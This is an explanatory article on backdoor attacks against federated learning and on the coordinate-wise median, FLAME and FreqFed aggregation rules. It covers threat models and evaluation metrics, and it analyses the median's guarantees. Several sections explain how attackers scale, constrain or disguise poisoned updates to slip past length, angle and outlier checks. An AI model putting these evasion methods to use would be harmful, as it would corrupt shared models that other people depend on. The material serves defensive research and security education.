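# Median, FLAME and FreqFed: three robust aggregation rules for federated learning and how they fare against backdoor attacks

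## Federated learning, backdoors and how a defence is measured

Federated learning lets many devices or organisations train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its data to itself. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or household gadgets. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, to a central server that coordinates the training. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its name. One of its examples is the phone keyboard, where typed text is useful for training a model to predict the next word but includes passwords and private messages.

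The server cannot see how a client trained, so a dishonest client can return weights that carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Three rules for combining the clients' weights are meant to stop this. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, by Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), replaces the mean with the coordinate-wise median, the middle value of each weight taken separately. *FLAME*, by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), groups the clients' models by direction, shrinks updates that are too large and adds random noise. *FreqFed*, by Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2023), also groups the models, but first rewrites their weights as a sum of slow and fast waves. Any of these rules could keep the model accurate on ordinary inputs and still let the backdoor through, so a test has to measure both that accuracy and how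 often the backdoor works.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some of the clients, usually at random, and sends them the current global model. Each client trains that model on its own data for a few passes and returns the result, its local model. The server then turns the local models into the next global model by a formula called the aggregation rule. The difference between a local model and the global model it started from is the client's update. (Papers in this field often say "update" for both, which causes some confusion.)

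The simplest aggregation rule takes the mean. McMahan and colleagues named it federated averaging, or FedAvg. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes it as the most used rule. In every round of FedAvg, the models start from the same weights. This matters because averaging two neural networks weight by weight fails badly when they began from different random weights. When McMahan and colleagues started two digit-recognition models from the same weights and trained them on different data, the averaged model did better on the full training set than either model alone.

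In the original version a client's model counts in proportion to the number of examples it trained on. Much of the work on backdoors drops this weighting. With $n$ clients in the round, $W_i$ for the local model of client $i$ and $G_t$ for the global model after round $t$, the rule is then

$$G_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i .$$

Clients are weighted equally because the server has no data with which to check the dataset sizes they report. Suppose ten clients hold 500 examples each and one of them claims to hold 4,500. Its share of the average rises from a tenth to a half. Nguyen and colleagues use equal weights for this reason, and so does *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences.

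### Why the mean is open to attack

Equal weights stop a client from gaining influence by lying about its data. They put no limit on the numbers it sends.

In a simple example, one weight is 0.50 in the global model and training has nearly finished, so nine honest clients return 0.50 again. The tenth client is malicious and aims for 0.90. If it returns 0.90, the mean is (9 × 0.50 + 0.90) / 10 = 0.54, so the weight moves by only a tenth of the intended change. The attacker can instead multiply its update of 0.40 by ten and return 0.50 + 4.00 = 4.50. The mean is then (9 × 0.50 + 4.50) / 10 = 0.90, as intended. The same multiplication works on all the weights of a network at once.

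Honest updates are never exactly zero. If each of the nine clients had moved the weight up by 0.01, the result would be 0.909. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, point out that honest updates increasingly cancel one another as the global model converges, so late in training the attacker hits its target almost exactly. In their image classification tests, one malicious client raised the global model's accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% in one round, with no effect on the main task. An attacker who trained on poisoned data without enlarging the update failed to plant the backdoor in a single round.

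Yin and colleagues describe the weakness more generally. Their adversary is the Byzantine client, which may send anything, know the data and the algorithm completely, and collude with others. A single such client can skew a plain average arbitrarily far.

### Backdoors and untargeted poisoning

Attackers who corrupt a shared model may have one of two aims. Untargeted poisoning aims only to damage the model. Fereidooni and colleagues ran such an attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, with 49% of the clients malicious. Without a defence, the global model's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 10.0%, no better than random guessing. Nguyen and colleagues do not address untargeted attacks, which they consider an easier problem because testing the uploaded models exposes them. A server without data of its own would need help to run that test.

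A backdoor attacker wants the model to give a chosen output on a set of trigger inputs and to agree with the clean model on all others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues taught an image classifier to label green cars as birds, and a word predictor to finish certain sentences with a chosen word. In these cases the trigger is a feature that the input already has. In other attacks the attacker adds the trigger, typically as a small patch of pixels in the corner of a picture. The attacker can alter only the training data of the clients it controls, or it can also alter their training procedure and finished weights. The multiplication by ten described above is the crudest method of the second kind.

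### What the attacker and the server can do

FLAME and FreqFed assume the same threat model. The attacker controls fewer than half of the clients. It has full control over those clients, including their data, their training, the weights they send and whether they behave honestly in a given round. It also knows the aggregation rule, including the defence. It cannot control the server or the honest clients. The server follows the protocol and holds no client data.

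The limit of one half exists because the server has only the clients' models to judge by. If most of them are malicious and resemble one another, the server cannot tell from the models that the minority is honest, and a rule that looks for the majority will favour the malicious models.

Another, less obvious assumption is that the server can inspect each local model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that federated learning often uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined result, because individual models leak information about their training data. Under secure aggregation as they describe it, the server cannot run any rule that compares clients. Nguyen and colleagues respond with a version of FLAME that computes on encrypted or divided inputs, so the conflict may be resolvable, but only with extra computation.

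Other studies assume a weaker attacker. In BackFed, the attacker controls 10% of the clients and does not know the aggregation rule. Failure in that setting is stronger evidence against a defence, and success is weaker evidence for it, because the attacker is weaker than the one the defence's designers allowed for.

### Rates that describe an experiment

The poisoned model rate (PMR) is the share of clients that the attacker controls, so 25 malicious clients among 100 give a PMR of 25%. The poisoned data rate (PDR) is the share of a malicious client's training data that carries the backdoor. A high PDR trains the backdoor firmly into the client's local model but tends to push that model away from the honest ones.

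How much the honest clients' models differ depends on their data. Client data are iid (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are drawn at random from the same pool, and non-iid when the clients' data differ, for instance because each client holds photographs of different things. Real federated data are nearly always non-iid, and an honest client with unusual data returns an unusual model, so a defence that removes unusual models will also remove some honest ones.

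Fereidooni and colleagues set the mixture with an iid rate. Each client belongs to a group with one designated class. At an iid rate of 0.7, a client with 500 images draws 350 from the whole dataset and 150 from its designated class. With ten equal classes, about 35 of the 350 also fall in that class, so it makes up about 37% of the client's data. A rate of 1.0 gives iid data, and a rate of 0.0 gives each client a single class. Nguyen and colleagues use the same construction with the scale reversed, so their non-iid degree of 0.3 matches an iid rate of 0.7. A third convention draws the class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter makes the clients more uneven.

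### Attack success rate and main-task accuracy

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. The FLAME and FreqFed papers call it backdoor accuracy. Main-task accuracy (MA) is the share of untriggered inputs that the model gets right. A good defence keeps ASR low and MA close to that of a model trained with no attack and no defence.

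A model that nobody has attacked can still have an ASR above zero. Fereidooni and colleagues measured an ASR of 9.9% on such a model when they tested 3DFed, an attack that adapts itself to the defence. The test adds a patch to every image and counts the answer "ship" as a success for the attacker. About a tenth of the images really are ships, so the ASR includes ships that the model recognises correctly. The clean model had an MA of 84.3%, so these contribute about 8.4 points if ships are as easy to recognise as the rest. The model gets 15.7% of the remaining 90% of images wrong, and if those errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, they add another 1.6 points, for a total of 10.0. The ASR of 10.4% under FreqFed is therefore half a point above the baseline and does not mean that the backdoor works one time in ten.

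Leaving out the images that already belong to the target class removes most of this effect but not the ordinary errors. Those errors alone explain smaller baselines in the same experiments, 4.2% for an attack that uses rare, atypical images and 0.4% for one that splits its trigger among several clients. The baseline can be far higher when attackers optimise the trigger to resemble the target class. With one such attack, Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any client had sent a poisoned model. An ASR therefore needs to be compared with the result of the same test on a clean model.

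The ASR also changes from round to round. Dao and colleagues report its mean over the last 30 rounds of the attack, its peak in any round, and the lifespan, which is the number of rounds it stays above 50% after the attack stops. The peak matters because a user may be running that round's model, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well in even one round.

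Researchers also measure the precision and recall of rules that reject clients' models. Precision is the share of rejected models that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious models that the rule rejected. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and a rule rejects all 40 plus two honest ones, its recall is 100% and its precision is 95.2%. Nguyen and colleagues report a "true positive rate" but calculate it with the formula for precision, which matters when comparing their figures with those in other papers.

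### Two ways to fail

A defence can fail by leaving the backdoor in place or by ruining the model while removing it. As an extreme case of the second failure, Yin and colleagues note that a server which ignores all its clients and always outputs zero is completely safe from them but produces a useless model.

Nguyen and colleagues found both failures when they compared older defences under one attack. On a word-prediction task, Auror, which splits the clients into two clusters and discards the smaller, ended with an MA of 22.5%, against 22.7% with no attack, but its ASR was 100%. (Scores on this task are low because predicting the next word is hard.) On CIFAR-10, a defence that uses only clipping and noise reduced the ASR to zero but also lowered the MA from 92.2% to 78.9%. Krum, which selects the model closest to its neighbours, failed in both ways on the same dataset, with an ASR of 100%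 and an MA of 56.7%.

Routine testing reveals lost accuracy but generally not a surviving backdoor, because MA is measured on inputs without a trigger, where the attacker has taken care not to change the model's output. Even when the trigger is a natural feature of ordinary data, it is usually too rare to affect measured accuracy much. CIFAR-10 contains 30 green cars among its 60,000 images, so a model that misclassified all of them would lose 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, likewise describe backdoors as hard to detect under regular evaluation.

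The measured differences in MA are small enough to pass for chance. In the 3DFed test without a defence, the MA fell from 84.3% to 83.5% while the ASR rose to 94.6%. *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of backdoors in video anomaly detection, estimates that accuracy naturally fluctuates by two to three points either way under non-iid training, several times that drop. Fereidooni and colleagues also attacked a system that monitors household devices for traffic from Mirai, a botnet of hijacked devices. The undefended model missed 98.5% of the botnet's packets, yet its overall accuracy was 97.6%. With FreqFed in place, the model detected the botnet, but its accuracy was only 0.7 points higher, at 98.3%.

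Some backdoors are easier to notice because they lower MA. The attack with the divided trigger cut the undefended model's MA from 76.4% to 57.4%, a drop an operator would surely have noticed. But a defence can restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. In *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), an evaluation of defences for network intrusion detection, plain FedAvg had an accuracy of 73.9% and an ASR of 95.0% in the hardest setting. The defended models had accuracies between 91.1% and 92.4%, but their ASR was still between 93.0% and 96.8%.

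Researchers can measure ASR because they planted the trigger themselves. The operator of a real server does not know what the trigger is, or whether there is one, and so cannot use ASR to check whether a defence has failed.

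## How attackers shape a backdoored update

Since the server cannot measure ASR, it has to look for a backdoor in the weights that clients return. A local model's weights form a vector, and training a backdoor into the model changes the vector's direction, its length, or both. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three types of backdoored model. The first has an ordinary length but points away from the honest clients' models. The second points in nearly the same direction as those models but is much longer. The third resembles them in both direction and length because the attacker limited the training or scaled down the result.

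### Direction, length and single weights

The usual measure of length is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. FLAME measures direction by the cosine distance, which for two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

$$1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. In a model with only two weights, an honest update might be (3, 4), which has length 5. The update (30, 40) is ten times as long, but its cosine distance from the honest one is 0, so a server that checks only direction will miss it. A server that checks only length will miss the update (4, −3), which has the right length but a cosine distance of 1.

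Changing a single weight in a large model has little effect on either measure. Suppose an honest client changes each of 10,000 weights by 0.01, giving its update a length of 1. A malicious client returns the same update, except that it changes one weight by 0.20 instead of 0.01. Its update is only 2% longer, and its cosine distance from the honest one is less than 0.02. But that one value is still an obvious outlier when a rule compares clients weight by weight, as the coordinate-wise median does.

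Enlarging an update can change the direction of the local model but not that of the update itself, so it also matters which of the two the server compares. If the global model is (10, 0) and the update is (0, 1), the local model is (10, 1), about 6° from the global model. Multiplying the update by ten turns the local model to (10, 10), at 45°. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that a server could detect enlarged updates in this way. They also found that the honest updates in their tests were almost at right angles to one another. A malicious update does not stand out by its angle among such updates, so direction is a useful signal only if the honest updates point in somewhat similar directions.

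### Poisoned data and the distributed backdoor attack

The simplest attacker trains on poisoned data and returns the result without disguising it. Long local training, like a high PDR, turns the model's direction away from that of the honest models, and Nguyen and colleagues give the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) as an example. In DBA, the attacker divides a trigger, such as four short bars in the corner of an image, among several clients. Each client trains on images that carry only its own piece, and the attacker later gives the global model images with the complete trigger. DBA's designers reported that this was more effective than using one client with the full trigger, and harder to detect.

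Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, argue that the original comparison was unfair because the distributed attack had four clients and the attack it was compared with had one. They added a comparison with four clients that all use the complete trigger, and carried out 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised the ASR by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the configuration. When both versions were tuned equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points. The largest gains came from placing the pieces in the four corners of the image, whereas DBA's own layout puts them close together.

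Splitting the trigger did not hide the updates either. On CIFAR-10, each of the three filtering rules in the study accepted a smaller share of the split-trigger updates than of the complete-trigger ones. On two simpler datasets, the shares differed by no more than four percentage points. DBA therefore leaves the direction of each update exposed, and possibly its length. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) says that DBA attackers also scale up their updates, but of 15 later papers that Lian and colleagues checked, only one states whether it scaled them.

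What splitting does change is the backdoor itself. Models trained on pieces responded to their best single piece at a median of 86% of the ASR for the full trigger, against 19% for models trained on the full trigger. A test with the full trigger alone could miss a piece that still works. (Lian and colleagues found no such case when they tried to repair backdoored models, but none of the 15 papers had tested for it.)

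### Model replacement

Model replacement is the multiplication by ten from the earlier example, applied to every weight. If $G$ is the current global model and $X$ is the model that the attacker wants to put in its place, the attacker returns

$$G+\gamma\,(X-G).$$

If the round has $n$ equally weighted clients and the honest updates nearly cancel, a factor of $\gamma=n$ makes $X$ the next global model. A smaller factor moves the global model only part of the way to $X$. In the earlier example, where the attacker wanted to move a weight from 0.50 to 0.90, multiplying by five instead of ten moves it to 0.70. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that partial scaling can still achieve a high ASR, and that the submitted model was more accurate on the main task than a fully scaled one.

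On CIFAR-10, their attacker needed only 1% of the clients to match the ASR of a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. Scaling helped less in *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), where factors of five and ten raised the ASR only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy.

The multiplication preserves the update's direction but makes its length conspicuous. An attacker who controls several clients can hide the length by splitting the enlarged update among them, so that five clients each return a fifth of it. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this with five of the 100 clients in a round of word-prediction training, the lengths looked normal and the ASR was 50%. However, the five updates resemble one another, which a server could notice. The attacker can avoid this by splitting the update into perpendicular parts, but those parts have to be longer. An update of length 10 splits into five parallel parts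 of length 2, or five perpendicular parts of equal length, about 4.5 each.

### A limit on distance, and rare inputs

A server can respond to enlarged updates by clipping them to a maximum length. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes an attack that takes this limit into account. The attacker looks for a backdoored update short enough to stay within the limit after scaling. If the limit is 2 and the scaling factor is 10, the update can have a length of at most 0.2 before scaling.

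To keep a backdoored update within a length limit, the attacker uses projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker trains as usual, but whenever the model moves too far from the global model, they bring it back to the permitted distance and continue training. This produces a better backdoor than training without the limit and scaling the update down afterward. PGD keeps the update's length from standing out but does not restrict its direction.

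Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, combined PGD with edge-case backdoors, whose triggers are natural inputs that rarely occur. For CIFAR-10 they used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the dataset does not contain, and labelled them "truck". Rarity protects the backdoor because honest clients have few examples that would correct it. When honest clients held half of the plane photographs with the right labels, the attack was weaker, though still fairly strong. Rarity does not disguise the update, however, and attackers who trained on the planes without a distance limit usually ended up far from the global model.

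Rare triggers can also require smaller updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured how long the update vector had to be to make a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", and found a length of 53.3. Replacing "is" in the trigger with the less common "tastes" reduced the length to 26.7. Keeping the original trigger but changing the ending to the much rarer "palatable" increased it to 89.5.

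Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect short backdoored updates. It starts from adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. Suppose that alterations of size $\varepsilon$ are enough to fool a network on each of $N$ inputs. Under certain conditions, the network then has a backdoored version that gives the wrong answer on the same inputs without any alteration, and that differs from the original in one layer by at most

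$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{N}}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ (the smallest singular value of the layer's activation matrix) is larger when the layer responds to the inputs in more distinct ways. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $N=100$ and $\rho=2$, the change is at most 0.5. They also derive a lower bound, which rises as the backdoor inputs come closer to ordinary ones and so again favours rare triggers.

The theorem shows only that such a model exists. Averaging still dilutes the change, so the attacker again needs a longer update, more clients or more rounds.

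### Building the check into the training

PGD deals with one particular check. Constrain-and-scale, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, can in principle deal with any check that the attacker knows about. The attacker trains its model to minimise

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{class}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{ano}}.$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on a mixture of clean and backdoor inputs, so a low value means the model does well on both the main task and the backdoor. $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how abnormal the model would look to the server. It could be the distance from the global model, the cosine distance or a more elaborate measure. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms, and at $\alpha=1$ the attacker ignores detection.

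Suppose the attacker has two candidate models. Model A has a strong backdoor but looks odd, with $L_{\text{class}}=0.10$ and $L_{\text{ano}}=0.80$. Model B has a weaker backdoor but looks fairly normal, with $L_{\text{class}}=0.30$ and $L_{\text{ano}}=0.20$. At $\alpha=0.9$, A scores 0.17 and B scores 0.29, so training favours A. At $\alpha=0.5$, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.25, so training favours B.

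After training, the attacker scales the update as in model replacement, but only as far as the check allows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a simpler version, train-and-scale, works better when the server checks only the update's length. The attacker trains without any constraint and then scales the update to the length limit.

Nguyen and colleagues cite constrain-and-scale as an attack that produces a backdoored model close to the honest ones in both angle and length. How close it gets depends on what the attacker includes in $L_{\text{ano}}$. If the term covers only length, a defense can still detect the model by its angle or by outlying weights. A check that compares clients with one another is harder to include, because the attacker cannot see that round's honest models, but it can estimate them by training a clean model of its own.

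The adaptive attack 3DFed has the same aim. Lian and colleagues list it among the methods by which a single client keeps its update from looking abnormal beside the others. The signal it hides will depend on the defence it has adapted to, but the update still has to be strong enough to affect the average.

### Weights that honest clients seldom change

A backdoor fades after the attacker leaves, because honest clients keep changing the weights that encode it. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) slows this by putting the backdoor in weights that honest clients seldom change much. A small number of weights account for most of the length of an honest update. The attacker identifies these from the global model's change in the previous round and avoids changing them.

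For example, suppose the global model's last change over five weights was (0.50, −0.40, 0.02, −0.01, 0.03), and the attacker wants to submit (0.30, 0.10, 0.20, −0.25, 0.15). The first two weights account for more than 99% of the squared length of the global model's change, so the attacker sets its own changes to those weights to zero and submits (0, 0, 0.20, −0.25, 0.15).

With this step, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 50% for 67 rounds after the attacker left, compared with 11 rounds without it, in a next-word prediction test on a server that clipped long updates. Lian and colleagues tried an adapted version on images, and it did less well than a plain attack, though they warn that their version may underperform the tuned original.

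Neurotoxin is meant to make a backdoor last but does little to hide it. In the example, it shortens the update from 0.47 to 0.35, but the update's cosine distance from the honest change rises from 0.60 to 0.95. The update also changes the fourth weight 25 times as much as the honest clients did, which could stand out under a rule that works weight by weight. The example exaggerates the effect on the angle, since the method works best when the attacker avoids only a small percentage of the weights.

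### Results without a defence

Nguyen and colleagues tested four of these attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 models in 2021.

| Attack | ASR | MA |
|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | 81.9% | 89.8% |
| DBA | 93.8% | 57.4% |
| Edge-case | 42.8% | 84.3% |
| PGD | 56.1% | 68.8% |

The figures show that each attack worked at the time, but they can't be used to rank the attacks. Nguyen and colleagues took each attack's settings from the paper that introduced it, so the conditions differ between rows. Of the four, only constrain-and-scale had an MA close to the 92.2% they measured without an attack.

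### Stealth against strength

The three defences rely on a trade-off between an update's stealth and its strength. An update that differs greatly from the honest ones can plant a backdoor quickly, but the server can reject it, shrink it or ignore its extreme values. Updates similar enough to honest ones to get through are supposed to do little harm.

If the server accepts no update longer than $S$, and $z$ of the $n$ clients it averages are malicious, the attacker can shift the mean by at most $zS/n$ in a round. With one malicious client in ten and $S = 1$, the shift is at most 0.1. If the backdoor needs a shift of 1, the attacker cannot plant it in a single round.

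The limit rises with the number of malicious clients, which makes the argument weaker than it sounds. Nguyen and colleagues gave 80 of 200 clients randomly varied PDRs, so that the malicious models filled the gap between the honest ones and the obvious outliers. Used alone, FLAME's clustering step rejected only honest models, and the ASR was 100%. Each malicious model looked normal enough to pass, but their combined effect planted the backdoor. The complete rule stopped the attack. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the trade-off, saying that updates tuned to resemble honest ones have less impact and that the noise removes what is left.

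Attacking over many rounds weakens the trade-off further. As a simplified model, let $x_t$ be how far the global model has moved towards the backdoor after round $t$, and let honest training undo a fraction $r$ of that movement in every round. Then

$$x_{t+1}=(1-r)\,x_t+\frac{zS}{n},$$

and $x_t$ levels off at $zS/(nr)$. With a shift of 0.1 per round and $r=0.05$, it would level off at 2, and it passes the required 1 in the 14th round. With $r=0.2$ it levels off at 0.5 and the backdoor never takes hold. What matters is therefore how the attacker's push compares with the rate at which honest clients erase it. Edge-case triggers and Neurotoxin both reduce $r$, so they help a stealthy attacker even though they do not disguise its updates.

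The attacker also has to take part often enough. If it participates in one round in ten, with $r$ still at 0.05, the movement never exceeds about 0.25. When $r$ is close to zero, though, even rare contributions add up. Wang and colleagues found something similar with edge-case backdoors, where attackers who took part in as few as one round in a hundred still planted the backdoor gradually if training went on long enough. They also suggest that slow accumulation is why edge-case attacks without a distance limit succeeded against clipping.

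Nguyen and colleagues found that honest updates become shorter as training proceeds, so a backdoored update must also be shorter to look honest. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted late in training last much longer than those planted early, so they are erased more slowly.

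## Coordinate-wise median: the rule, its guarantee and its limits

The coordinate-wise median limits how far a minority of clients can move any single weight. The server makes no attempt to work out which clients are malicious. For each weight in the model, it sorts the values that the clients returned and keeps the middle one. If $n$ clients take part in the round and client $i$ returns $W_{i,k}$ for weight $k$, the new global model has

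$$G_{t,k}=\operatorname{median}\,(W_{1,k},\,W_{2,k},\,\dots,\,W_{n,k}).$$

With an even number of clients, the server usually takes the midpoint of the two middle values. The server can apply the rule to local models or to updates with the same result, because the two differ only by the old global model, which is the same for every client.

The rule takes little computation and has no settings to tune. Yin and colleagues point out that the server does not need to know what share of the clients is malicious. Their second rule, the trimmed mean, discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. That share must be at least as large as the share of malicious clients.

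Because the server takes the median of each weight separately, the result can differ from every update the clients sent. If three clients return the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0), so the global model does not change even though every client sent a nonzero update.

### Three examples with nine clients

Suppose seven honest clients return updates of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05, 1.1 and 1.2 for one weight, and two attackers return 100. The mean of the nine values is 23. The median is 1.05, close to the honest clients' own median of 1.0, and it would still be 1.05 if the attackers had sent a million. Two attackers can move the middle position by only one place among the honest values, up to 1.05 or down to 0.95. While honest clients are in the majority, the median can't leave the range of their values, so an attacker gains nothing by multiplying its update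 by ten. (Five attackers among the nine could set the weight to whatever they liked.)

Shifting the median by one place changes it only slightly here because the honest values lie close together. In a second example, the honest clients return −0.6, −0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the two attackers each return 0.6. The median moves from 0 to 0.2. The attackers' values are not outliers, since one honest client returned a larger one. The attackers could have shifted the median just as far by returning 0.2. With the attackers at 0.6, FedAvg would have moved less than the median, from 0.04 to 0.17.

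The attackers can also reverse the direction of training. If they both send −0.1, the median is −0.1, although the honest average is slightly positive. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, attackers can make the median point against the true gradient on average. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The attack becomes easier as the true gradient nears zero during training, because the honest clients' gradients still vary while the part they share shrinks. In the first example, where the honest clients all send updates of about 1, two attackers can't reverse the direction.

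Attackers can exploit the spread of the honest values without seeing them. In an attack called "a little is enough", they estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients and send a value a small number of standard deviations from the mean. The resulting bias is hard to detect in any one round but builds up over many, as in the simple model of repeated attacks given earlier.

The third example has no attackers. Three of the nine clients hold pictures of a rare class. Learning that class requires a certain weight to rise, so these clients return 1. The other six have none of these pictures and return 0. The mean is 0.33 and the median is 0. If this happens in every round, the weight never moves, and the global model does not learn the class.

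### What Yin and colleagues proved

Yin and colleagues analysed a setting in which each client computes the gradient on all its data, and the server takes the median of these gradients and moves the model one step. In their notation, $m$ is the number of clients and $n$ is the number of examples that each client holds (elsewhere $n$ counts the clients). The malicious share is $\alpha$. After enough rounds, with high probability, the distance between the trained model and the best possible one is at most of the order

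$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}+\frac1n\right).$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. It also leaves out the number of weights, which matters a great deal.

The first term is the error the attackers contribute. A client with $n$ examples computes a gradient that differs from the true one by a random amount, typically proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and the attackers can shift the median by some fraction of that spread. If 20% of the clients send very high values, the median falls at the 62.5th percentile of the honest values instead of the 50th. For normally distributed values, this shifts the median by about 0.32 standard deviations, regardless of the number of clients.

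The second term is sampling error, which remains even when nobody attacks. The third arises because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. Averaging over more examples makes the distribution of each client's gradient more symmetric, so this term shrinks quickly as $n$ grows.

With $\alpha=0.2$, $n=500$ and $m=100$, the three terms are about 0.0089, 0.0045 and 0.0020. Raising the number of clients to 10,000 cuts the second to 0.00045 and leaves the first unchanged. Halving the first term requires half the share of attackers or four times as much data per client. Yin and colleagues also prove that no rule can improve on the first two terms in general, so these terms are not specific to the median. The trimmed mean avoids the third term but requires a stronger assumption about how rare extreme gradients are.

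The theorem has several conditions:

- The clients' data are iid.
- The loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually as the weights change.
- The variance and skewness of the gradients have upper limits.
- The average loss is strongly convex, which means that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

The loss of a neural network does not have this bowl shape. For smooth losses without it, Yin and colleagues prove the weaker result that at some point in training the true gradient becomes about as small as the error bound. Training therefore gets close to a point where it would stop, but that point need not be the best model.

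There is also a limit on the share of attackers, and it involves the number of weights $d$:

$$\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(1+nm\hat L D)}{m(1-\alpha)}}+0.4748\,\frac{S}{\sqrt n}<\frac12 .$$

Here $S$ is the limit on skewness, $\hat L$ measures how fast the gradient can change and $D$ is the width of the region in which the weights may lie. With 10,000 weights, 100 clients and $\alpha=0.2$, the square root is more than 11 even if the logarithm is only 1. The theorem therefore applies only when there are far more clients than weights, which rules out practically every neural network trained with federated learning.

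Yin and colleagues' experiments did not meet the proof's condition, but the median can still work in such cases. They divided the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at random among the clients. The malicious clients trained on reversed labels, with 0 swapped for 9, 1 for 8 and so on. The first model was a logistic regression with nearly 8,000 weights, trained by 40 clients, two of them malicious. Its accuracy was 88.0% with the mean and no attack, 76.8% with the mean under attack and 87.2% with the median under attack.

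The median did less well with a small neural network and one malicious client in ten. It raised accuracy under attack from 77.3% to 87.4%, compared with 90.7% for the trimmed mean and 94.3% without an attack. Yin and colleagues do not report the median's accuracy without attackers, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss the attack caused. Neither experiment included a backdoor trigger.

### The number of weights

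In the full version of the theorem, the error bound is multiplied by $V$, where $V^2$ is the sum of the gradient's variances over all the weights and so usually grows with the number of weights. In Yin and colleagues' linear regression example with $d$ weights, $V$ grows like $\sqrt d$.

Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee*, write the number of weights $d$ into the rate for a related algorithm, which also uses the median:

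$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(\alpha+\sqrt{\frac dm}\right)+\frac1n .$$

In this form, only the sampling error grows with $d$. *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (2023) gives a similar bound but warns that the limit on the variance also depends on $d$, so the explicit $\sqrt d$ factor doesn't capture the bound's full dependence on $d$.

The second example shows where the extra error comes from. Two attackers shifted one weight by 0.2 without sending an unusual value. If they do this to 10,000 weights, the error vector has a length of 0.2 × √10,000 = 20. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes the same weakness to attacks that are small in every coordinate but large in total length. Non-iid data make these attacks harder to tell from normal variation, because honest clients already differ so much on each weight.

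Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, object that the skewness condition is hard to verify and unlikely to hold in practice. They drop it and assume only that the variance of the gradient is limited in every direction. The median's error is then of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha d}{n}+\frac{d^2}{nm}},\qquad\text{against a best possible}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{n}+\frac{d}{nm}} .$$

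The first expression is $\sqrt d$ times the second, so with 10,000 weights the median's bound is 100 times the optimum. At least part of this gap comes from the median itself rather than the proof, since Zhu and colleagues also argue that any method based on the coordinate-wise median must have a worst-case error of at least order $\sqrt{\alpha d/n}$.

Zhu and colleagues instead propose rules that look at how the weights vary together, which can reveal many small shifts in a common direction. These rules take much more computation, so for their experiments the researchers had to split each layer into blocks of 1,000 weights and run the rules on each block separately.

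### Why a small gradient error can hide a backdoor

In these theorems, Byzantine robustness concerns the loss on ordinary data. That data does not include triggered inputs, so the true gradient contains no information about how the model should treat them.

Suppose an image classifier's score for "truck" is the sum of each pixel's brightness times a weight, and 100 pixels in one corner are black (brightness 0) in every ordinary image. An attacker who raises each of those pixels' weights by 0.01 changes the model by a vector of length only 0.1. Ordinary images keep the same scores, so the loss on them and its gradient are also unchanged. When a white patch covers the corner, giving each pixel a brightness of 1, the score for "truck" rises by 1. The backdoor works if that is enough to make "truck" the winning label.

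The weaker theorem, which doesn't require strong convexity, guarantees only that training reaches a point with a small gradient, and the backdoored classifier can be such a point as easily as the clean one. The stronger theorem bounds the distance to the best model, which would limit the backdoor if the bound were tight enough. But that theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires strong convexity and this model's loss is flat along all 100 of the weights that the attacker used.

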